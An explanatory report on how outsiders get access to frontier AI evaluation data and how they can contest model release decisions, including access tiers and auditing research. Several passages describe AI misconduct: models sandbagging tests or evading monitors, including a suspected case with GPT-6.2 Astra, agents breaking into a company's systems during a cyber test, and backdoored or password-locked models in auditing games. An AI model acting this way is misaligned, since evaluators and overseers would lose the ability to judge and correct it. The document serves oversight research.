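# Independent access to evaluation data and public challenge to frontier AI deployment

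## What does it take to challenge a decision to release an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The boundary is a convention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build such models and decide when to put a new one into use. This deployment decision may open the model to everyone, to selected customers or only to the developer's own staff. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI gave only a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, its model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Challenging a deployment decision on technical grounds means arguing from evidence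 that the developer has misjudged the model or its safeguards.

Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Evaluation data means everything such a test uses and produces, including the tasks, settings, scoring rules, scores and transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one test run, with the model's inputs, outputs and actions. People outside the company usually see only a summary in the system card, a document in which the developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, typically at release.

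A safety case is more ambitious than a system card because it presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, but in September 2026 it called them "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

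An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. What the evaluator can find out depends heavily on access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings, such as the weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the activations (the values it computes while handling an input). The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that the access needed depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to show that a system discriminates unlawfully, but commenters told the agency that judging the damage from malicious use of an advanced model could require much more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing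 Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with "employee-like" privileges.

### From training to the published report

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

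During training, the developer keeps the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and tests it. Problems at this stage can delay all later stages. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after agents running on other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Next, the developer's own staff start to use the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends, before allowing internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how, through internal use, a company could unknowingly hand its AI research to a model that schemes against it. The developer has therefore usually made one deployment decision, to use the model internally, before the public hears of a launch.

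Testing for dangerous capabilities depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists avoiding such underestimates as an aim that developers' policies share. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, so it built an internal test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. Based on this evidence, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its framework.

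The developer then adds safeguards and tests them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model during a task.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's procedure for deciding whether to release a model gives an outsider a vote. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.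 The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

Developers publish the details behind a release decision at the end of the process. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and promised the details in the system card at launch. It released the model and the card together two days later. Anyone who wanted to contest the decision before it took effect had little to work from besides the announcement.

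### Whose decision is it?

There is a serious case for leaving release decisions to the developer. The developer knows the model best, and customers will hold it responsible if things go wrong. Much of the evidence is also sensitive. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but even they accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Test results are also only part of the decision. Anthropic argues that the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections. A critic who knows only one model's scores cannot judge that risk. Developers also sometimes hold models back without prompting from a regulator. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has kept from release because it needed more time to meet the company's own standards.

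The opposing view emphasises that users, bystanders and governments bear the risks of a release that, as Brundage and colleagues put it, they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. The company deciding whether to release the model is also competing for market position. Drawing on political theory, Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people accept power as rightful when they can understand the reasons for its decisions and have those decisions reviewed, and that good performance does not replace either. This argument is about what the public believes to be legitimate, so it does not show that open challenge makes decisions technically better. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing that in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They argue that thorough documentation gives governments and third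 parties the information they need to avoid both too much caution and too little.

The two positions are closer than they look. People can have a right to reasons they can test without having a veto, and Anthropic itself writes that its safety recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments were adequate. The two sides still disagree about the period before such third parties exist, when the developer chooses who reviews its evidence and when.

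### What a technical challenge needs

For decisions that AI systems make about individuals, Abiri asks for a channel that people can use in practice, an impartial forum with guaranteed access to the record, and remedies that correct the problem. A challenge to a model's release needs much the same, but the developer must first state the grounds for its decision. Otherwise, critics have to guess at the developer's argument, and the developer can always reply that it relied on something else. OpenAI's announcement about Astra states its grounds fairly well. It gives the threshold, the main tests, the safeguards and the conclusion that these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But it doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so critics can dispute how strong the safeguards are but can't show that they fall short of the required standard.

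A developer's stated reasons for releasing a model are of limited use if outsiders cannot examine the evidence for them. Anthropic has a useful test for this in its policy on Risk Reports, the periodic documents in which it assesses its models' dangers: a report is "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Critics in that position can still test the released product with its safeguards switched on. Finding no problems that way proves little, and the developer can respond to any they do find by saying that its fuller data support the opposite conclusion.

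A critic with grounds and evidence also needs a forum that must listen, because a developer can ignore a published essay. Such a forum has a duty to consider substantial objections and answer them, and Abiri insists that its jurisdiction should not depend on the company's goodwill. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, made those decisions more transparent, but its dependence on Meta limited its independence and its access to data. Anthropic's arrangement for Risk Reports goes part of the way. The company asks external reviewers to publish their comments, including any disagreements, within 30 days of receiving a report, but it does not commit itself to reply.

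The forum must also be able to change something. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An outside challenge is effective if it can lead to similar results, such as a delay, a further test, a narrower release or a corrected system card. Otherwise people learn, in Abiri's phrase, that "process" is "a performance". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks who checked an AI system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome, and looks to buyers, insurers and owners to act on the answers. Courts and regulators can also act where the law gives them the power.

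### Checking, repeating and rebutting

Critics can challenge a release decision in three ways, each harder than the last. They can check whether a report supports its own conclusion, repeat the developer's test, or build a rival technical case with their own evidence and argument for a different conclusion about the risk.

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model gives novices no meaningful help with a dangerous laboratory task. Its evidence is a human uplift study, a trial that compares people using the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The developer recruited 40 people with no laboratory training and gave half of them the model. Four of the 20 people with the model completed the task, as did three of the 20 without it.

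**Checking the report.** The critic needs only the system card for this, provided that it is detailed enough. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to begin with the claim and only then turn to the data, and the same order suits a critic. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their checklist for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but most of it carries over to a trial with people. The critic would ask:

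- What threat does the test stand for, and what result would have counted as meaningful help?
- Which version of the model did the participants use, and with which safeguards on?
- How did the developer choose the participants, and what training and time did they get with the model?
- Who scored the attempts, and how often did the scorers agree?
- How uncertain is the result?
- What finding would have overturned the conclusion, and did the developer write that down beforehand?

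In this case, the question about uncertainty is the most damaging one. Success rose five percentage points, from 15% to 20%. With 20 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of nearly 20 points to a rise of nearly 30. The trial is therefore compatible both with no help and with help that almost triples a novice's chance of success. These results support the statement "We did not detect an effect", but not the conclusion "No meaningful help".

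The trial's participants may also not match the developer's threshold. Anthropic's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. If the hypothetical developer uses a similar threshold, a trial of people with no training tested the wrong group. The critic can work all of this out without access to the evaluation data, but cannot confirm the figures of three and four that way.

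To repeat the test, the critic would ask for the task materials, the instructions to participants, the scoring guide, the same version of the model with the same settings and safeguards, and the transcripts with each person's score. The easiest check is to rescore the original attempts without knowing which participants had the model. If the transcripts show that a safety filter blocked the model's answers in nine of the 20 sessions, the trial measured the model and the filter together. That may be a fair test of the product, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do without the filter.

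Repeating the whole trial is harder. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a public set of questions about laboratory protocols but changed them from multiple choice to open-ended, so an outsider using the public version would be running a different test. They add that even a very detailed report may not be enough for outsiders to repeat a test, because the developer may have used private models, tools or tests. Developers also do not necessarily expect anyone to try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier Anthropic policy at 50% on this point because the company promised to publish key materials but did not require third parties to replicate the results.

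Even a perfect repetition, with another 40 people and the same filter, would leave the critic about as uncertain as before, because it would use the same design.

**Building a rival case.** Now the critic has to design a better trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 15% to 25%, it would need about 250 people in each group, or 500 in place of the developer's 40. The critic would also ask for:

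- the model without its safeguards, to measure what it can do
- the model as released, to see whether novices can get round the filter
- time and permission to elicit its full ability, perhaps with further training
- specialists, and a harmless task that closely resembles the dangerous one
- the developer's evidence on how well it protects the weights from theft
- freedom to publish the result.

Suppose 62 of 250 people with the unfiltered model succeed, and 37 of 250 without it. The difference is ten percentage points, with an interval from about three to 17, so the model helps. The developer can still answer that the public will only ever get the filtered version. To rebut that, the critic has to show that novices can bypass the filter, or that somebody could plausibly steal the weights and remove it. Anthropic itself recommends that developers argue against both possibilities.

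The access that makes such a case possible can also make others trust it less. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* observes that the evaluator with the best access may not be the most independent, and suggests independent replication and controlled access to data as partial remedies. Even if the critic overcomes these problems, the two sides may agree on every number and still disagree about whether ten points is "meaningful". A larger trial will not settle this, because the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, and to whom.

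## What evidence lies behind a release decision, and who sees it?

Critics of real releases, like the critic of the laboratory trial, have to ask the developer for nearly everything. To produce each percentage in a system card, somebody wrote the tasks, chose the prompts and tools, ran the model and graded what it did. Unlike the developer, most outsiders cannot go back over those steps.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any ordinary user, and only a select few got in early or saw more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what a developer could share, and the list is much longer than what evaluators usually get. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and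 Innovation (CAISI), have sometimes seen more than most private testers, including a model's written reasoning and internal documents. Since October 2026 a few embedded evaluators have had wider access still. Contracts differ, but the usual position looks like this:

| Evidence | Question it answers | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | What did the tester ask the model to do? | Everyone, if the benchmark is open; otherwise the test's owner and people the owner chooses |
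| Elicitation settings | How hard did the tester try to bring out the model's ability? | Each tester knows its own; the public gets a summary at best |
| Transcripts | What did the model do, and where did it fail? | Each tester has its own; the public gets excerpts at best |
| Scoring rules | What counted as success? | Usually the same people who see the test items |
| Scores | How well did the model do? | The public, for results that the developer reports |
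| Checkpoints | Did the tester examine the model that people now use? | The developer; selected evaluators and government bodies for days or weeks |
| Training data | Had the model already met the task in training? | The developer; since late 2026, some embedded evaluators |
| Monitoring records | What does the model do in real use, and do the safeguards catch it? | The developer; since late 2026, some embedded evaluators |
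| Records of internal use | What did the model do for the developer's own staff? | The developer; since late 2026, some embedded evaluators |

### Why a score needs its items

Scores are the easiest evidence to get, but they are hard to check on their own. In the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, for example, models make changes to real software projects, and automatic tests grade the results. OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026 and judged about 30% of its 731 public tasks to be broken.

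Suppose a model passes 60% of the 731 tasks, or 439. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 43%, if it passed all the broken tasks, to about 86%, if it failed them all. The published percentage doesn't show where in that range the score falls. Running the benchmark again doesn't help, because the faults are still there. To correct the score, a critic needs the tasks, the tests that grade them and the model's result on each task.

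Because these tasks are public, any skilled programmer with enough time could have done the audit, and anyone can now check OpenAI's verdict. Outsiders have good reason to check it, since OpenAI also builds models that the benchmark measures.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is less open. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, issued a corrected version in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Its staff could see them, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to many of them. Other mathematicians had no such access, so the public relied on Epoch to find and disclose the errors.

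Tests for dangerous capabilities are often private too, and the model's developer may also have written the test. OpenAI's internal cyber test for Astra is one example. Mistakes in such tests can also do more damage. A marking scheme that rejects correct answers lowers a model's score on a coding benchmark, but in a test of weapons knowledge it makes the model look safer than it is.

### Transcripts, checkpoints and records of use

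When a model scores low, an evaluator needs to know whether weak elicitation is the reason. Charnock and colleagues mention the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Reading it helps an evaluator tell whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it didn't know the answer or because its instructions forbade answering. Full transcripts help in the same way.

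OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The company's own biology tests suggested little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card. Thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The two sets of tests may also have measured different things. The scores alone don't show why the results differed, but someone with both sets of transcripts would have a fair chance of finding out.

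Even transcripts are becoming less dependable. Much of their value lies in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model managed to underperform in evaluations undetected.

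Evaluators who test a model before release usually work on a checkpoint, and the developer may keep changing the model afterwards. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. Evaluators have limited means of detecting such changes, so their results may describe a mixture of versions, none of which is quite the model the public gets.

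Training data could show whether a model solved a test or remembered the answers, a Question OpenAI had about Astra's ExploitBench score. Outside evaluators would have had trouble checking this because, according to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely if ever receive training data. That has begun to change, as IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four evaluators cover training and evaluation data, checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs".

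Records of real use have an advantage over all of these tests because they show the model doing actual work. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools for a customer. Such records come too late to inform the model's first public release, but they bear on whether the developer should keep it in use and what to expect from its successor. However, they also contain customers' work, and Anthropic keeps customer data off limits even to the evaluators inside the company, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

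Records of internal use, by contrast, exist before the launch. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, found that external evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly among its own staff. OpenAI could therefore have known a lot about how the model behaved at work before those tests were complete. Some of this evidence is now reaching evaluators. Under the November agreements, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions in training, and examine whether models tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

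### How developers decide what outsiders test

Developers have their own reasons for using outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessors guard against blind spots and "self-confirmation" and build trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see that information and report their evidence and conclusions.

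OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. The most open-ended is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods to test, for example, whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI may give the team early checkpoints, selected internal results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

In a methodology review, outside reviewers examine OpenAI's experiment instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The experiment tested whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous through further training. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure to run it. Over several weeks, the reviewers saw test outputs and details of the training method and made recommendations. OpenAI published a list of the ones it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A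 critic of a release would want the same kind of answer, but these reviewers received it because OpenAI had invited them to take part.

OpenAI also asks subject specialists to test a model on tasks in their field. For GPT-5, biology experts invented scenarios, used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which also answers harmful requests, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice. Their judgement can reveal things that a fixed set of questions misses, although their scores are only estimates.

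All three methods can produce useful evidence, but the developer decides which one to use. By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models and information that it intends for the public, and it gives them more when it thinks an evaluation requires it. Anthropic narrowly limits the scope of some reviews. It asked SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to review only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August 2026 Risk Report, so even a thorough review would not cover flaws elsewhere in the report.

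### What evaluators get in practice

The Future of Life Institute's unusually specific record for GPT-5 shows that external evaluators received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The deepest access any evaluator had included the model without its safety filters and a helpful-only version. This is generous for black-box testing, and it lets an evaluator measure abilities hidden by the public version's refusals. The record lists no access to weights or activations.

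Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators' direct access to a model's chain of thought as rare across the industry and limited to pilots, in which developers sometimes shared a fixed set of examples. OpenAI says that several organisations received such access. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI was describing only its selected partners.

Some evaluators get assurances instead of evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This gave METR some context, but an evaluator cannot analyse a one-line assurance.

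Evaluators often cannot publish what they see. OpenAI's contract excerpts class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and any work evaluators produce using them. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval to publish this material. The definition covers unreleased "versions and snapshots", so transcripts from an early checkpoint could stay confidential even after the finished model is released. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators may freely publish results from tests they rerun on the released model. OpenAI also has the final say on how its system cards describe evaluators' work.

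The same problem arises when an evaluator has much deeper access. METR reviewed the pace of Anthropic's research in 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. The public received METR's assessment, but Anthropic did not release most of the evidence behind it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

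Other developers' practices vary widely. Google DeepMind let outside testers query Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off but did not name them. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had shared a helpful-only model with testers, also unnamed. The institute's record contains no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Much of this information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey.

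Even established access arrangements depend on the developer's willingness to continue them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let AISI, a government institute with more than 100 technical staff, test their new models. AISI nevertheless appears among the testers of GPT-6.2 two months later.

### Days and weeks

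Developers only sometimes disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. The fullest list comes from miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, who compiled it with the help of an AI model, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original documents. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports for these periods:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
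|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
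| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Other sources support some of these figures. The Future of Life Institute reports that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5 was more than two weeks and at most three. Charnock and colleagues also report less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini would agree if the one in the system card is in working days. SecureBio's eight days of access, from 2 to 9 April, covered two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

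The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. None of the reported testing periods in the table is that long. GPT-5's comes closest. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July, four weeks before the release, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. Some developers report longer periods. Google DeepMind gave one tester between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for its longest arrangement.

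With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to use tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones to the model, build the software that lets it work through long tasks, or repeat a test that failed. Technical problems make this worse. Brundage and colleagues describe faults that appear only after hours of testing and limits on how many queries an evaluator can send. If an evaluator has three working days, losing one to such a fault removes a third of the testing time. Evaluators could not run a trial with 500 novices, like the one the critic needed in the earlier example, on this schedule.

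Short tests are better at revealing dangerous capabilities than at supporting a developer's claim that a model is safe. If a model carries out a dangerous task on the second day, the evaluator has learned something important, and a longer test would only add detail. The evaluator learns much less from a week of failures, because the elicitation may have been too weak.

Giving evaluators more time occupies the developer's staff and can delay a release. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator's careful results describe an outdated version. Giving the evaluator successive checkpoints would reduce this problem, but only if the evaluator had time to repeat the important tests on each one.

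Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

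## How much access does an outsider need to build a rival technical case?

The access a critic needs depends first on what the critic wants to prove. One attack that others can repeat is enough to show that a model can break into an up-to-date browser, and the tester needs only skill and a way to query the model. A decision to release a model usually depends on claims that a danger is absent, which take much more evidence to support.

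### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,000. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails in no more than about 0.3% of runs, which still allows 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. For other test sizes, dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs.

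The true failure rate may be zero, but 1,000 runs can't establish that. If the model failed once in every 10,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of producing a failure. A critic can calculate this without any access to the model, as long as the system card gives the number of runs.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. People who want to misuse a model don't pick their prompts at random, and some failures occur only with specific inputs. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific input sets off, could pass 30,000 ordinary tests, or many more, and still fail every time somebody enters the trigger. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, so the result depends on the tester's elicitation techniques.

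### What each level of access can support

Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time.

At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, but they get much more than an ordinary customer. They can query several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the chain of thought, and switch the safety filters on and off. The developer tells them which dangerous topics the training data covered and makes brief statements about its own test results. Evaluators have at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think this supports only basic assurance, since evaluators will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities. They consider it suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

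AL2 adds fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on the evaluator's own data, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model's refusals conceal. Log-probabilities partly avoid the sampling problem, because an evaluator can see how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. An evaluator at this level can say more about what a determined user could do with the model and how well its safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could already offer AL2.

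AL3 combines white-box access with a detailed breakdown of the training data, the developer's full test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days. It should allow the most accurate assessment, and Charnock and colleagues suggest it for cases where the deployment decision depends on the results. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

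Brundage and colleagues grade the audit as a whole, including what the auditor learns about the company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves:

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
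| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals, internal documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no large training run in secret | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
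| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible.

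The examples in the table all favour the company, but an auditor could reach the opposite conclusion with the same confidence. A critic can therefore work out which level a particular accusation requires. AAL-1 may be enough to refute the claim that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. The critic needs the internal records that come with AAL-2 to show that the developer reported only its favourable results, and AAL-3 or higher to support an accusation of systematic concealment.

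AL1 would give the critic the model with and without its filter for the laboratory trial with 500 novices, but probably not enough time. Testing the effect of further training would require AL2. The critic would need the company's security documents to argue that somebody could steal the weights. Brundage and colleagues include those documents at AAL-2.

### The case against black-box audits

Both frameworks assume that deeper access leads to better conclusions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for this. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of proprietary models got black-box access and limited documentation. Casper later co-wrote both frameworks, so they are not independent support for his view.

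Casper and colleagues argued that black-box auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditors may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Their results also depend on the questions they ask, and a developer that knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access lets auditors fine-tune the model, look for the internal causes of its behaviour and use stronger attacks. Some of these attacks use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

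Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, assessed black-box access more favourably. They regarded it as the minimum for an informative audit, but they also saw advantages in it. The auditor observes what the system does in practice, can use the same method whatever the model's internal design, and creates fewer risks than deeper access would.

This debate was mostly about which techniques each kind of access makes possible. Researchers found it harder to test whether those techniques lead auditors to the right answer, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's hidden flaws. They have since used auditing games to get round this problem, in which one group trains a model to have a flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

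Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it queries did not.

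Casper and colleagues would have predicted this result, but the experiment was small. Only one team was limited to querying the model, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. If the training data made the difference, auditors may sometimes need documents more urgently than access to the model's internals.

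Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers trained some models to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a password. Other models were not trained to underperform but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors misjudged most of the models, even after they were allowed to train them. Reading transcripts did not help much, because the underperforming models had learned to imitate a weaker model. Probes, which are small programs that check a model's activations for signs of deception, worked better but also raised false alarms.

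Fine-tuning produced the most useful result. When the auditors trained a model on one correct answer to a test, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the method didn't reliably identify those that were. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, only what it can do after the training. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that choose to underperform.

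### When black-box tools do better

Sheshadri and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that white-box access is less useful than Casper and colleagues expected. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any was right.

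With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%, higher than any white-box tool did. They used a second AI model to produce many varied prompts, for instance by writing the opening words of the target's answer or by asking the target to continue a text outside the usual chat format.

In one case, the model secretly gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The ordinary agent rarely noticed, and none of the white-box tools helped. When a black-box tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model.

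These results also have limits. "Black-box" here includes control over the input format, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. The agent often had useful white-box evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so a human expert might do better. The results also depended heavily on the training method. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat the ordinary chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will also find those that arise naturally.

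*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports that current white-box tools give no clear advantage to AI agents that investigate other models. Casper and colleagues' case for fine-tuning has therefore held up better than their case for inspecting a model's internals. A critic with limited bargaining power may gain more from permission to fine-tune the model and control the input format than from a copy of its activations.

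### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether auditors could make up for limited access to a model with more data or more computing power. They simulated auditors with small neural networks, also called probes, and trained them on three tasks. In each task they varied three things:

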